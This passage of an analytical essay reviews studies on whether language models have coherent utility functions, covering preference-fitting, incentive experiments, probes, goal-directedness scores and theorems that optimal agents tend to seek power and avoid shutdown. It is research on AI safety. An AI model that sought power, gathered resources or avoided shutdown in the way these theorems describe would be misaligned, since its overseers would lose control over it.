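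However, the severity of the violations could explain many of the successes. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every block, and most of the models' rankings put physical care first or second. A model that estimated severity and ignored the principles would give similar results.

Some of the successes also depended on the order in which the model saw the situations. In the fifth block, Gemini's choices fitted one ranking in the original order and another when the researchers swapped the two situations in each pair. Both sets of choices count among the 36. But the two rankings disagree on 20 of the 21 pairs, so for each of those 20 Gemini gave the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders. The same is true of Llama 4 in that block. A model can therefore produce two consistent rankings even if its numbered answers barely change when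 the situations are swapped.

The failures are also a problem for a simple version of shard theory. Wasson and colleagues analyzed the sets separately, so if each block and presentation order activated one ranking, every set would have passed the first test, but twenty-four failed. The relevant context would have to be narrower, perhaps the particular pair of situations.

A random mixture of rankings did worse than a single ranking, even though a single ranking is a special case of a mixture. This is possible because the single-ranking test looks only at majorities. Suppose a model always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but chooses X over Z only half the time. Its majority choices do not contradict the ranking XYZ. But a mixture could produce the first two results only if every ranking in it put X above Y and Y above Z, and the model would then always choose X over Z. The mixture test also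 requires the probabilities to match a mixture almost exactly, so small errors can cause a failure. The 47 failures therefore do not show that a mixture would predict badly, and they do not contradict Chawla and colleagues, who asked which model predicted best.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini was one of them, although none of its separate sets fitted a mixture. Averaging can produce a fit to a mixture even when no separate set has one, but if every set fits a mixture, the average will too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. Their results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking matches its ranking in both orders of the fourth block, but the warning about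 averaging still holds.

The study offers only a limited test of shard theory's main prediction. Each block used different situations, so a change of ranking between blocks might reflect only the change in options. The order of presentation was the only context that varied while the options stayed the same. Reversing that order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. This is strong evidence that context affects the choices, but it doesn't indicate that different moral considerations became active.

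### A maze network with two destinations

Better evidence about changing considerations comes from a much simpler system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner co-wrote, examined a neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

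Mini and colleagues tried to predict which route the network would take in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two destinations forked. They used the straight-line distances to the cheese from the corner and from the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. These three distances predicted 82.4 percent of the outcomes correctly. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time, so using the distances eliminated a little over a third of the errors.

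A single utility function can explain an effect of distance in steps, since a maximizer that values both destinations and dislikes walking should prefer the nearer one. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. A maximizer should not care that the cheese is just behind a wall if the way round is long. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. Another possibility is that the network uses straight-line distance as a rough estimate of walking distance, so its goals would stay the same but its estimates would sometimes be wrong.

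The researchers also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of them appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' values with values from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers, they could often steer the network toward a location they chose, though not toward every location. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

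A maximizer would also need to represent the cheese's position, so finding these channels does not decide between the accounts. In the examples that Mini and colleagues present, the network follows a false cheese signal near the corner where training had placed the cheese and ignores one far from that corner. This fits shard theory particularly well, because an influence learned through reinforcement should behave this way. However, the evidence comes from a network of 3.5 million parameters with one task, and language models may differ.

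### Writing the context into the utility function

A defender of the single utility function can reply that the function itself can depend on context. Sometimes this is clearly right. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, so a person who takes one only on wet days can be described by a single utility function. Similarly, the maze network might maximize a function that values cheese more when it is close in a straight line, and the dinner assistant might value healthy food more on evenings when the doctor was the last topic.

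Adding contexts makes the function less informative. With 500 outcomes, each added context requires up to 500 more utilities. In the earlier example, a second set of utilities would raise accuracy from 95 to 100 percent. That gain may justify the extra utilities if the researcher has named the two contexts in advance and the extra utilities also predict new choices. Treating every question as a new context would make the claim untestable again.

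The rewritten function can also yield a prediction that shard theory does not. Suppose a conversation has just ended with the overdue bill, and the user asks the assistant to set a standing dinner order for evenings when the doctor comes up last. A maximizer with the context written into its utility function values the healthy dinner on those evenings regardless of the current context, so it should order that one. An assistant that acts on whichever shard is active now should tend to order the cheap one. Mentioning the doctor in the request might activate the health shard, so the researcher would need to teach the assistant a neutral label for those evenings beforehand.

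This difference matters for the instrumental convergence argument. An agent that takes its other contexts into account has a reason to save money now for dinners it will want later. A system that acts only on its active shard may have no such reason, even if the same context-dependent function fits all its past choices.

### Whether shards merge under reflection

Another reply is that today's systems have many shards, but the shards will probably merge. *Shard Theory* suggests that sophisticated shards may negotiate with one another, which might explain why people's values change when they reflect on morality. Some shards may also crowd out others. If a shard for health keeps someone away from sweet shops, the shard for sweets will rarely be active and will receive less reinforcement. Either process could produce a system that behaves much like a maximizer of one function, as Wentworth and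 Lorell expect of a committee whose members can agree in advance. Finding several rankings in a current model would then be weak evidence about more capable ones.

There is little evidence for such a trend. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before they answer, and their choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity. One of these, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest excess in the runaway-car task. Gemma 4 31B is newer and larger than Gemma 3 12B, but its estimated number of rankings was lower for the runaway car (one, compared with about two) and higher for jokes (about three, compared with one). Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in all their models and left open whether reasoning would make choices more orderly.

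Thinking about one question at a time is also different from reflecting on a whole set of conflicting choices. A researcher could show a model its own conflicts, ask it to settle on a ranking, and then present the same options in contexts that the discussion never mentioned. The ranking should still hold if the model's shards have merged. If it holds only while the discussion is in view, the discussion is just another context that the model's choices depend on. Anyone who expects merging should say beforehand how much reflection it takes, since otherwise they could blame every failure on too little reflection.

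## Testing fitted preferences on behaviour that was not used to fit them

If a utility function describes what a language model is trying to bring about, it should predict more than the answers it was fitted to. Someone who would rather save pandas than cockroaches will probably also work harder at a fundraiser for pandas than at one for cockroaches. New behaviour is a better test of a fitted function when it has less in common with the original questions. The table lists kinds of evidence from least to most independent.

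| New evidence | What it shares with the fit | What could produce a success without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Outcomes, wording and answer format | Any stable ranking |
| Reworded questions | Outcomes and answer format | A stable sense of which news sounds better |
| Free-form decisions | The subject of the question | A habit of naming the best-known option |
| Effort on another task | Only the outcome on offer | A learned link between high stakes and careful writing |
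| Behaviour after the researcher changes the ranking | Only the ranking itself | A broad change in the model's manner |

### New pairs and new wordings

Testing on held-out pairs of outcomes does little more than guard against overfitting. Every outcome in those pairs has already appeared in the pairs used for fitting, so the fitted preferences will predict the held-out choices if the system ranks outcomes stably, whatever the source of that ranking.

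In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives (of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals), and the fourth concerned political policies. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000. The domain average was highest for religions (0.986) and lowest for policies (0.921). The number of lives at stake may explain some of this difference. In the religion domain, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes each saved 1,000 people and its three lowest each saved one, so always picking the larger number would predict many of the choices in that domain.

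Rewording is a harder test, especially of the distances between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used these distances to calculate exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N of them:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then looked for the number of people in one group that had the same utility as a given number in the other. If both curves have the same slope a, one life in the first group is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second.

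One reader reran the released code on GPT-4o and found that an atheist's life was worth 5.9 Christian lives. But the original question mentioned only the people each option would save. When the reader also listed those who would die under each option, which made the opportunity cost explicit, the rate fell to 1.4. The rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. (Mazeika and colleagues had reported roughly 10.)

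The order of the groups did not change in these comparisons, but the distances between them did. Because the exchange rate is an exponential function of the gap between the curves, a fall from 5.9 to 1.4 means the gap shrank by about four fifths relative to the slope. A function that gets only the order right could therefore badly mispredict choices between gambles.

Mazeika replied that the questions ask which of two pieces of news implies a better world, and that making the options mutually exclusive changes the worlds being compared. He also said that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. The first point is reasonable, but it limits what the original numbers mean. Finding out how a model would divide scarce medicine requires the wording in which saving one group means not saving the other. The reader's test was informal and covered only two models, so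 there is no more reason to treat 1.4 as the true rate than 5.9.

### Decisions in the model's own words

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They fitted utilities to the possible answers and checked how often each model chose the answer with the highest utility. Models with higher exam scores did so more often, and the largest models did so more than 60 percent of the time. They concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

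This is better evidence than held-out pairs, because the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing a letter. The significance of the 60 percent figure depends on the number of options, since random choice would succeed half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. A model that always favoured the most famous painting would also do well, because it would favour the same one in both formats. A researcher could reduce this problem by using options that are equally well known.

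The share of exact matches doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. When the best painting has a utility of 0.90, naming one with a utility of 0.85 counts the same as naming one with a utility of −2. Reporting the average utility lost would show whether the 40 percent of answers that missed look like near ties.

Critics also objected that a model in this test only states what it would do. Mazeika answered that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That answer is fair for a chatbot giving advice, but an agent with access to a bank account can recommend one charity and donate to another.

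*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to standard preference questionnaires gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than the same models' choices in strategic games did. The environmental weight was high for every model in the questionnaires and substantially lower in the games. The difference could partly reflect beliefs about the partner, since a player also has to guess what the partner will do. But predicting play from the questionnaires alone would have overestimated the weight given to the environment in the games.

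### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman's main experiment tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They told each model that it was in a writing competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English.

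Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes. The majority verdict counted. Of the 8,400 pairs, 54 percent ended in a tie, and the win rates below leave these out.

To check that the tasks and judges could detect a difference in effort, Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons. They added a plea to do the best possible work, told the model it was a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one, or attached a harmful outcome to winning, such as funding for bioweapons research.

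| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a high-ranked outcome did so in none. The plea also made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, but a high-ranked outcome added fewer than two. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the result.

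The preferred side's win rate did not rise detectably as the gap in utility grew. The slope was 0.0040, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. In a separate comparison with a contest that offered no outcome, the slope for the utility of the outcome itself was also indistinguishable from zero, at 0.0047 with an interval from −0.0060 to 0.0154. These results do not support the explanation that the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough, because the preferred side should then have won more often at larger gaps.

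These intervals do not rule out a modest effect. An analysis that adjusted for the model, task and domain estimated a slope of 0.007 per unit of utility, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.032. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units. At the upper end of the interval, the win rate would be about 12.5 percentage points higher for the largest gap than for the smallest, which is still much less than the plea's effect.

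In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred side won 57.3 percent of the time. The two researchers say elsewhere that this excess came entirely from the policy domain and seemed to reflect worse work for low-ranked policies rather than better work for high-ranked ones. If they are right, the utilities predicted a little behaviour, although training against certain political content could have lowered both the ranking of those policies and the quality of the work done for them.

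### Objections to the incentive study

The models could probably have done better on the writing tasks, although readers suggested that they may already have been doing their best, which would leave no room for an incentive to work. Begging the models to try harder raised quality above a baseline prompt, while offering them high-ranked outcomes produced writing that won only 48.6 percent of the time against the same baseline. A model that wanted the outcome could have written as well as it did when begged.

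The objection does apply to other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman chose the writing tasks after finding that even a strong plea did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. On one coding test, models solved 57.7 percent of problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5 percent with a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent with nothing at stake. These figures are uninformative if the models were already at their limit. Because the writing tasks were selected this way, 76.8 percent also overstates how much pleading helps on tasks in general.

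The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes lowered quality even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief far more often than suspicion. This answer is weaker, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons may write worse whenever they come up, whether or not it thinks the funding is real. The essay prompt also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which an obedient model might take to mean it should ignore the prize. Researchers could address both problems by committing to real donations, giving the model evidence of them, and dropping that instruction.

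Training may also have broken the link between effort and preference. Developers reward models for good answers whatever the subject, so a model might care about outcomes and still write every essay to the same standard. One could look for the link in models that have had only the initial training on text, before developers teach them to be assistants. But if training has removed the link, a good fit still does not show that the model is a maximizer, because the fitted utilities do not govern how hard it works.

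A satisficer would also produce this result. It would write an essay that meets its usual standard, whatever the prize, and do better only when an instruction raised that standard. The experiment does not show that the models are satisficers, but a maximizer of the fitted utilities should have behaved differently.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of incentive value, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The second conclusion needs care, because an agent that distributes medical aid could do harm through biased choices even if it wrote equally good reports about every patient. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

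### Motivation for different tasks

One reader objected that earlier work had already found preferences that drive behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two attempts. When a model had to choose between two tasks, it tended to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate session. When it made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average.

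Motivation also had a correlation of between 0.33 and 0.41 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model. That accounts for 11 to 17 percent of the variation in quality.

These results compare one task with another, whereas Zhou and Ackerman changed only the prize. The tasks included counting from one to a billion, physical activities and requests that raised legal problems. Models sometimes explained a low rating by saying they were unable to do the task. A rating may therefore be partly a prediction of how well the model will perform, so the correlation between ratings and performance does not necessarily mean that wanting to do a task improves the work. Nahum and colleagues also stopped the model after it chose between tasks, so it never had to do the one it chose.

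Some of their other tests kept the task the same. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference reduced both effort and quality. This message resembles Zhou and Ackerman's plea in reverse, since it includes the advice that there is "no point in trying hard". Messages meant to raise motivation reliably raised the ratings, but their effects on the work varied by model and message.

The threat of losing money produced the most awkward result for Zhou and Ackerman, increasing effort and performance more than the promise of a $1,000 reward did in every model except Llama 3.1. Consequences can evidently affect how well a model does a fixed task in some conditions. But Nahum and colleagues had not measured how much each model valued money, so the result does not show that a fitted utility would have predicted the effect. The models may simply have learned from human writing that people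 facing a loss try harder.

### Why probes are not an independent check

Looking inside a model might seem to avoid these problems. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did, which Mazeika and colleagues call direct evidence that the models represent utilities.

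But the probes learned from the same choices that the utilities were fitted to. A model computes its answers from its activations, so if the answers follow a stable ranking, the activations must contain information about that ranking. This would be true even if the model ranked outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sound. A probe that finds this information confirms that the choices have a pattern, which the fit had already shown.

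The probes worked from the model's representation of a single outcome. This means that much of the information that determines a choice is present before the model compares two options. That is evidence against the model choosing by rules that depend entirely on the particular pair, but not against it using a simple cue such as the number of people saved, which is also a property of a single outcome.

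A researcher could make the evidence more independent by training a probe on forced choices and then using it to predict something else, such as which of two charities an agent gives money to. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would give even better evidence. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they steered their maze network by editing its activations. If the same edit changed forced choices, donations and the quality of essays as the utilities predict, it would be much more likely that these behaviours have a common cause. The researcher would also have to edit the activations along a direction for cheerfulness, to check that this doesn't have the same effects.

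Retraining is another way to intervene. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its utilities resembled those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. A stronger test would retrain a model to rank a few outcomes differently in forced choices, then give it a budget to spend. If the retraining changed the model's goals, spending should change on those outcomes and stay the same on others. If spending changed a little on every outcome, the retraining may have only changed how the model responds in general.

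### Fixing the goal in advance

The problem of what a utility function may be about disappears if the researcher assigns the goal before seeing any behaviour. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues did this with building blocks and measured the models' abilities separately. Their score is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

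Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16.2 cm. To estimate what the model's abilities allow, the researchers record its errors when it measures single blocks with a noisy ruler. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors but always uses the two blocks that seem tallest. If the simulated towers average 17 cm, the score is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6.

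Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

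A satisficer would get a low score, but so would a model trained to finish quickly or a maximizer that valued short answers as well as tall towers. The researcher could test whether a preference for brevity explains the low score by varying how many words each measurement takes.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. If a model was also careless in the small task used to measure its abilities, they would underestimate those abilities and its score would be too high. They found that models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait.

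Beliefs also need to be measured separately. Someone who sees only that a doctor treated a patient cannot tell whether the doctor thought illness likely, or thought it unlikely but dreaded missing it. If the chance of illness is 20 percent, treating minimizes expected harm only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy person, but if the chance is 60 percent, missing it need only be two thirds as bad.

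In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for their probabilities as well as their decisions, then fitted the costs that best explained the decisions given those probabilities. Across four areas of medical diagnosis, they found that many models had some internal coherence but significant weaknesses in describing their own preferences and in adopting a user's.

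A model that treats whenever the chance of illness is at least 20 percent, without weighing any costs, would look like a perfect maximizer that considers a missed illness four times as bad as needless treatment. The fit alone therefore can't show whether the model weighs costs. Asking the model to adopt a user's costs is a better test. If the user says that a missed illness is nine times as bad as needless treatment, a model that weighs costs should lower its threshold to 10 percent, while one with a fixed rule would keep it at 20 percent.

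## Testing instrumental convergence without assuming a maximizer

Someone who treats a high utility-fitted score as a warning of power-seeking infers both that the system is a maximizer and that a maximizer will gather resources and keep its options open. Even if the score reveals a maximizer, what the system seeks depends on its goal, so the claim about power needs its own evidence. Suppose a maximizer would take extra resources in 90 percent of tasks, a rival kind of system in 30 percent and a random chooser in 50 percent (all invented numbers). A researcher who thinks the three equally likely should expect resource-taking in 57 percent of tasks. In the earlier example, a high score left a 50 percent probability that the system was a maximizer and a 47 percent probability that it was the rival kind, which would raise the expected rate only to 61 percent. The researcher would learn far more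 by offering the system some resources and observing whether it takes them.

### Why most goals favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, the best policy for most goals is one that keeps options open. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper formalizes "highly intelligent agents" as optimal policies, so the theorem assumes maximization.

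They define the power of a state s as:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The formula averages over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose an agent can go left, to a single ending, or right, to a junction from which it can pick any of three endings. Each ending has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the ending it reaches. The left ending has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An optimal agent goes right unless the left ending is the best of the four, so it goes right three quarters of the time.

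The theorem doesn't need rewards to be uniformly distributed. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways, and the highest reward lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In the paper, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour going right as favour going left. The result holds when the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. Shutdown usually leads to no other state, so for most reward functions an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best to avoid it.

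Counting arrangements does not measure how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may arise more often than others, and a developer who wants the left ending will reward it on purpose. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

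A maximizer also does not always move toward higher POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where doing so is a detour for most reward functions. In a simple example of how this can happen, one road leads to a junction with endings X and Y, and another leads to a junction with ending Z and a path to the first junction. The second junction has more POWER because all three endings can be reached from it. But an agent that slightly prefers earlier rewards takes the second road only if Z is the best of the three endings, which happens a third of the time.

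### Satisficers facing the same choice

Satisficers can go right less often than an optimal agent, just as often, or more often, depending on how they search. In the table, every satisficer accepts an ending worth at least 0.5.

| Decision rule | How often it goes right |
|---|---|
| Takes the best of the four endings | 75% |
| Accepts the left ending if it is good enough, otherwise goes right | 50% |
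| Checks the right endings first, and goes left only if none is good enough | 87.5% |
| Picks at random among good-enough endings, or among all four if none is | 75% |
| Picks any ending at random | 75% |

Going right in three quarters of trials would not show that a system was maximizing, or even that the rewards affected its choices. The individual choices are more informative. When the left ending is worth 0.6 and the best right ending 0.9, an optimal agent goes right, while a satisficer that checks the left ending first goes left. The two agents choose differently in 28 percent of all cases, nearly always because the left ending is good enough but not the best.

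*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorem to rules other than maximization, provided they are retargetable. A decision rule has some adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from left to right if every setting that makes it choose left can be rearranged into one that makes it choose right. If each of those settings has n such rearrangements, with no overlap among the resulting settings, then at least n times as many settings make the rule choose right as make it choose left. For the optimal agent in the example, n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

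The satisficer that picks at random among good-enough endings is retargetable. It favours left only when the left ending alone is good enough, and swapping that ending's reward with any of the others makes it go right. The satisficer that checks the left ending first is not retargetable, because it goes left in all 24 arrangements of the rewards 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Turner and Tadepalli's general result covers rules that depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes, but this satisficer's choice also depends on the order in which it checks them.

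Their theorem therefore weakens the link between maximization and power-seeking in both directions. A system can tend to keep its options open without being a maximizer, so a low utility-fitted score is not reassuring. Keeping its options open is also weak evidence that a system maximizes anything, since even choosing an ending at random meets the theorem's condition.

It also matters whether the setting targets actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. If climbing down the ladder is the only way to survive, a rule that someone can retarget between actions will tend to choose one of the other four and die, but most reward functions over later outcomes favour climbing down. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful in practice. To apply the theorem, a researcher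 must therefore know whether the system chooses actions for their consequences.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing which items are rewarded cannot send it elsewhere. A method that explores the whole level could produce agents that go almost anywhere, depending on the reward. This claim is about what a training method would produce across many settings, but a safety tester usually has one trained model. The tester could know that three quarters of reward arrangements favour going right and still not know which way that model will go.

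In *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, a forum post about the paper, Turner calls the study of optimal policies "a red herring for alignment". He also says that the earlier paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent optimizes. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained network does not necessarily optimize reward, so a result about most reward functions may not hold for most trained systems.

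Another problem, which a reader of the post pointed out, is that comparisons based on "most" can form a cycle. Suppose three settings give option A scores of 1, 2 and 3, option B scores of 3, 1 and 2, and option C scores of 2, 3 and 1. A beats B in two of the three settings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A researcher therefore cannot always use the theorem's comparisons to rank several options by how strongly goals in general favour them.

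### How strong the tendency is

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that instrumental convergence gives us reason to expect machine superintelligence to end in existential catastrophe by default. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. Gallow supposes that a random process selects an agent's desires and asks which choices instrumental rationality then favours. He finds some biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward keeping one's present desires. The second is on Bostrom's list of convergent means, along with self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. The first differs from these because an agent can often leave less to chance by staying at home.

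A bias can also be real but far too small to support a prediction of catastrophe. Suppose an agent can take ending A, take ending B, or toss a coin between endings C and D, with rewards again independent and uniform. The coin toss has the highest expected reward 29 percent of the time, while A and B each have it 35 percent of the time, because the average of two rewards tends to be closer to the middle of the range than a single reward.

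A defender of instrumental convergence could reply that the bias toward open options can be very large. If going right led to 99 endings instead of three, an optimal agent would go right 99 percent of the time. But the size of the bias depends on how finely someone describes the endings. If the left ending is a parked robot and rewards can depend on which of 99 bays it parks in, both directions have 99 endings and the bias disappears. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that real goals distinguish more outcomes that require power than outcomes that don't.

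Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, agents might still tend to preserve their goals, but an agent that let its goals change would not be making a mistake.

Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Anyone designing a test needs one too. Suppose more land would raise the chance of growing a hundred trees from 99.0 to 99.1 percent. If anything that raises the probability of success promotes the goal, then buying the land does. A satisficer might still decline, because 99 percent is good enough. A researcher should therefore report how much a resource raises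 the chance of success, not just whether it does.

### Do language models value things as means?

Mazeika and colleagues looked for instrumental values in the utilities they fitted to language models. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. Suppose a promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion −1. If one starting state leads to promotion with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that values the starting states only as means should give them utilities of 0.4 and −0.6.

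For each scenario, the researchers found the final-state rewards that best accounted for a model's utilities. They call the remaining misfit the "instrumentality loss". This loss fell substantially as models' exam scores rose, which they interpret as a sign of emerging goal-directed planning. The loss was much higher when they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely.

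The interpretation of this control depends on whether the models were given the new probabilities. If they were, models that valued hard work only as a means should have assigned it less utility, and the loss should have stayed low, so the high loss would count against instrumental valuing. If the researchers changed only the value function they were fitting, the high loss shows that the models' utilities match ordinary cause and effect better than the reverse. That is some evidence of instrumental valuing, but a model that had learned how often people praise hard work would also pass.

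The value function is an expected utility, so the instrumentality loss is another utility-fitted measure. It also covers only models' stated preferences. Planning would mean choosing the hard work to get the promotion, and no longer choosing it once the promotion didn't depend on it.

Mazeika and colleagues rated each outcome in their study by how much personal power it would give an AI, separating coercive from non-coercive power. They then correlated these ratings with each model's utilities. The correlation for non-coercive power was moderately high, but it did not rise or fall as models became more capable. The correlation for coercive power fell as capability increased, and the larger models generally assigned low utility to outcomes that would give an AI this kind of power, although some capable models were exceptions.

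If more capable models wanted more power of every kind, both correlations should have risen. The positive correlation with non-coercive power is also hard to interpret. The outcomes include receiving $500,000 and becoming Google's chief technology officer, which most people would welcome. A model could rank them highly because it wants money and influence for some further purpose, because it wants them for themselves, or because it has learned what people like to receive. All the models saw the same outcomes and had no task that power would help with, so the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

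### Why a score cannot separate means from ends

MEG, which compares a noisy maximizer with random choice, has the same limitation. As the tree-planting example showed, a system that can affect the number of trees only through the land it acquires scores at least as high for land as for trees. We can convert any utility function over numbers of trees into one over amounts of land by giving each amount the average utility of the trees that would grow on it. Every decision has the same expected utility under both functions, so the noisy maximizers make identical predictions and get identical scores. A search over all utility functions for land includes this one and may find another that fits better.

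The theorem, by MacDermott and colleagues, requires that once we know how much land the system has, its decisions give no further information about the number of trees. Weather could break this condition. If the system buys less land in wet years because each plot then supports more trees, its decisions also give information about the weather. Because the amount of land it wants then varies with the weather, its score for land may be lower than its score for trees. But where the condition holds, we should expect a high score for land whether the system wants land only for trees or for its own sake.

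Breaking the connection between land and trees would test whether a system wants land as a means to trees or for its own sake. Suppose the system learns that a charity will plant exactly a hundred trees this year whatever the system does. Its MEG score for trees must now be zero, because a system cannot score above zero for something it cannot affect. If it stops buying land, it wanted the land as a means. If it keeps buying, it may want land for its own sake or just have a habit of buying it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that behaviour under such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

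### Changing only whether the resource helps

A researcher can run the same kind of test on a language model. Suppose the model has to find a short delivery route using a search program and earns a point for each kilometre it saves. It can exchange one point for an hour of computing time. In one condition, the hour is on a machine that runs the search program and would save about five kilometres. In the other, the machine cannot run the program. Everything else stays the same, including the exchange rate, the wording and the length of the prompt. Before the model chooses, the researcher asks it whether the extra hour would shorten the route, and analyzes the trials with wrong answers separately.

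The price matters because a maximizer has no reason to refuse something free, even if it is useless. The hour should also expire at the end of the task, since a maximizer might otherwise save it for later. Some trials should start with an already good route that the extra hour would still shorten by five kilometres.

| Account | Hour helps, poor route | Hour helps, good route | Hour cannot help |
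|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes points | Buys | Buys | Declines |
| Accepts a good enough route | Buys | Declines | Declines |
| Wants computing time for itself | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Buys whatever is on offer | Buys | Buys | Buys |

The researcher can distinguish the last two accounts by offering, on the same terms, something that is neither useful nor a resource, such as a coloured badge. Varying the length of the starting route can reveal a satisficer's aspiration level. None of this requires fitting a utility function, because the researcher set the points in advance.

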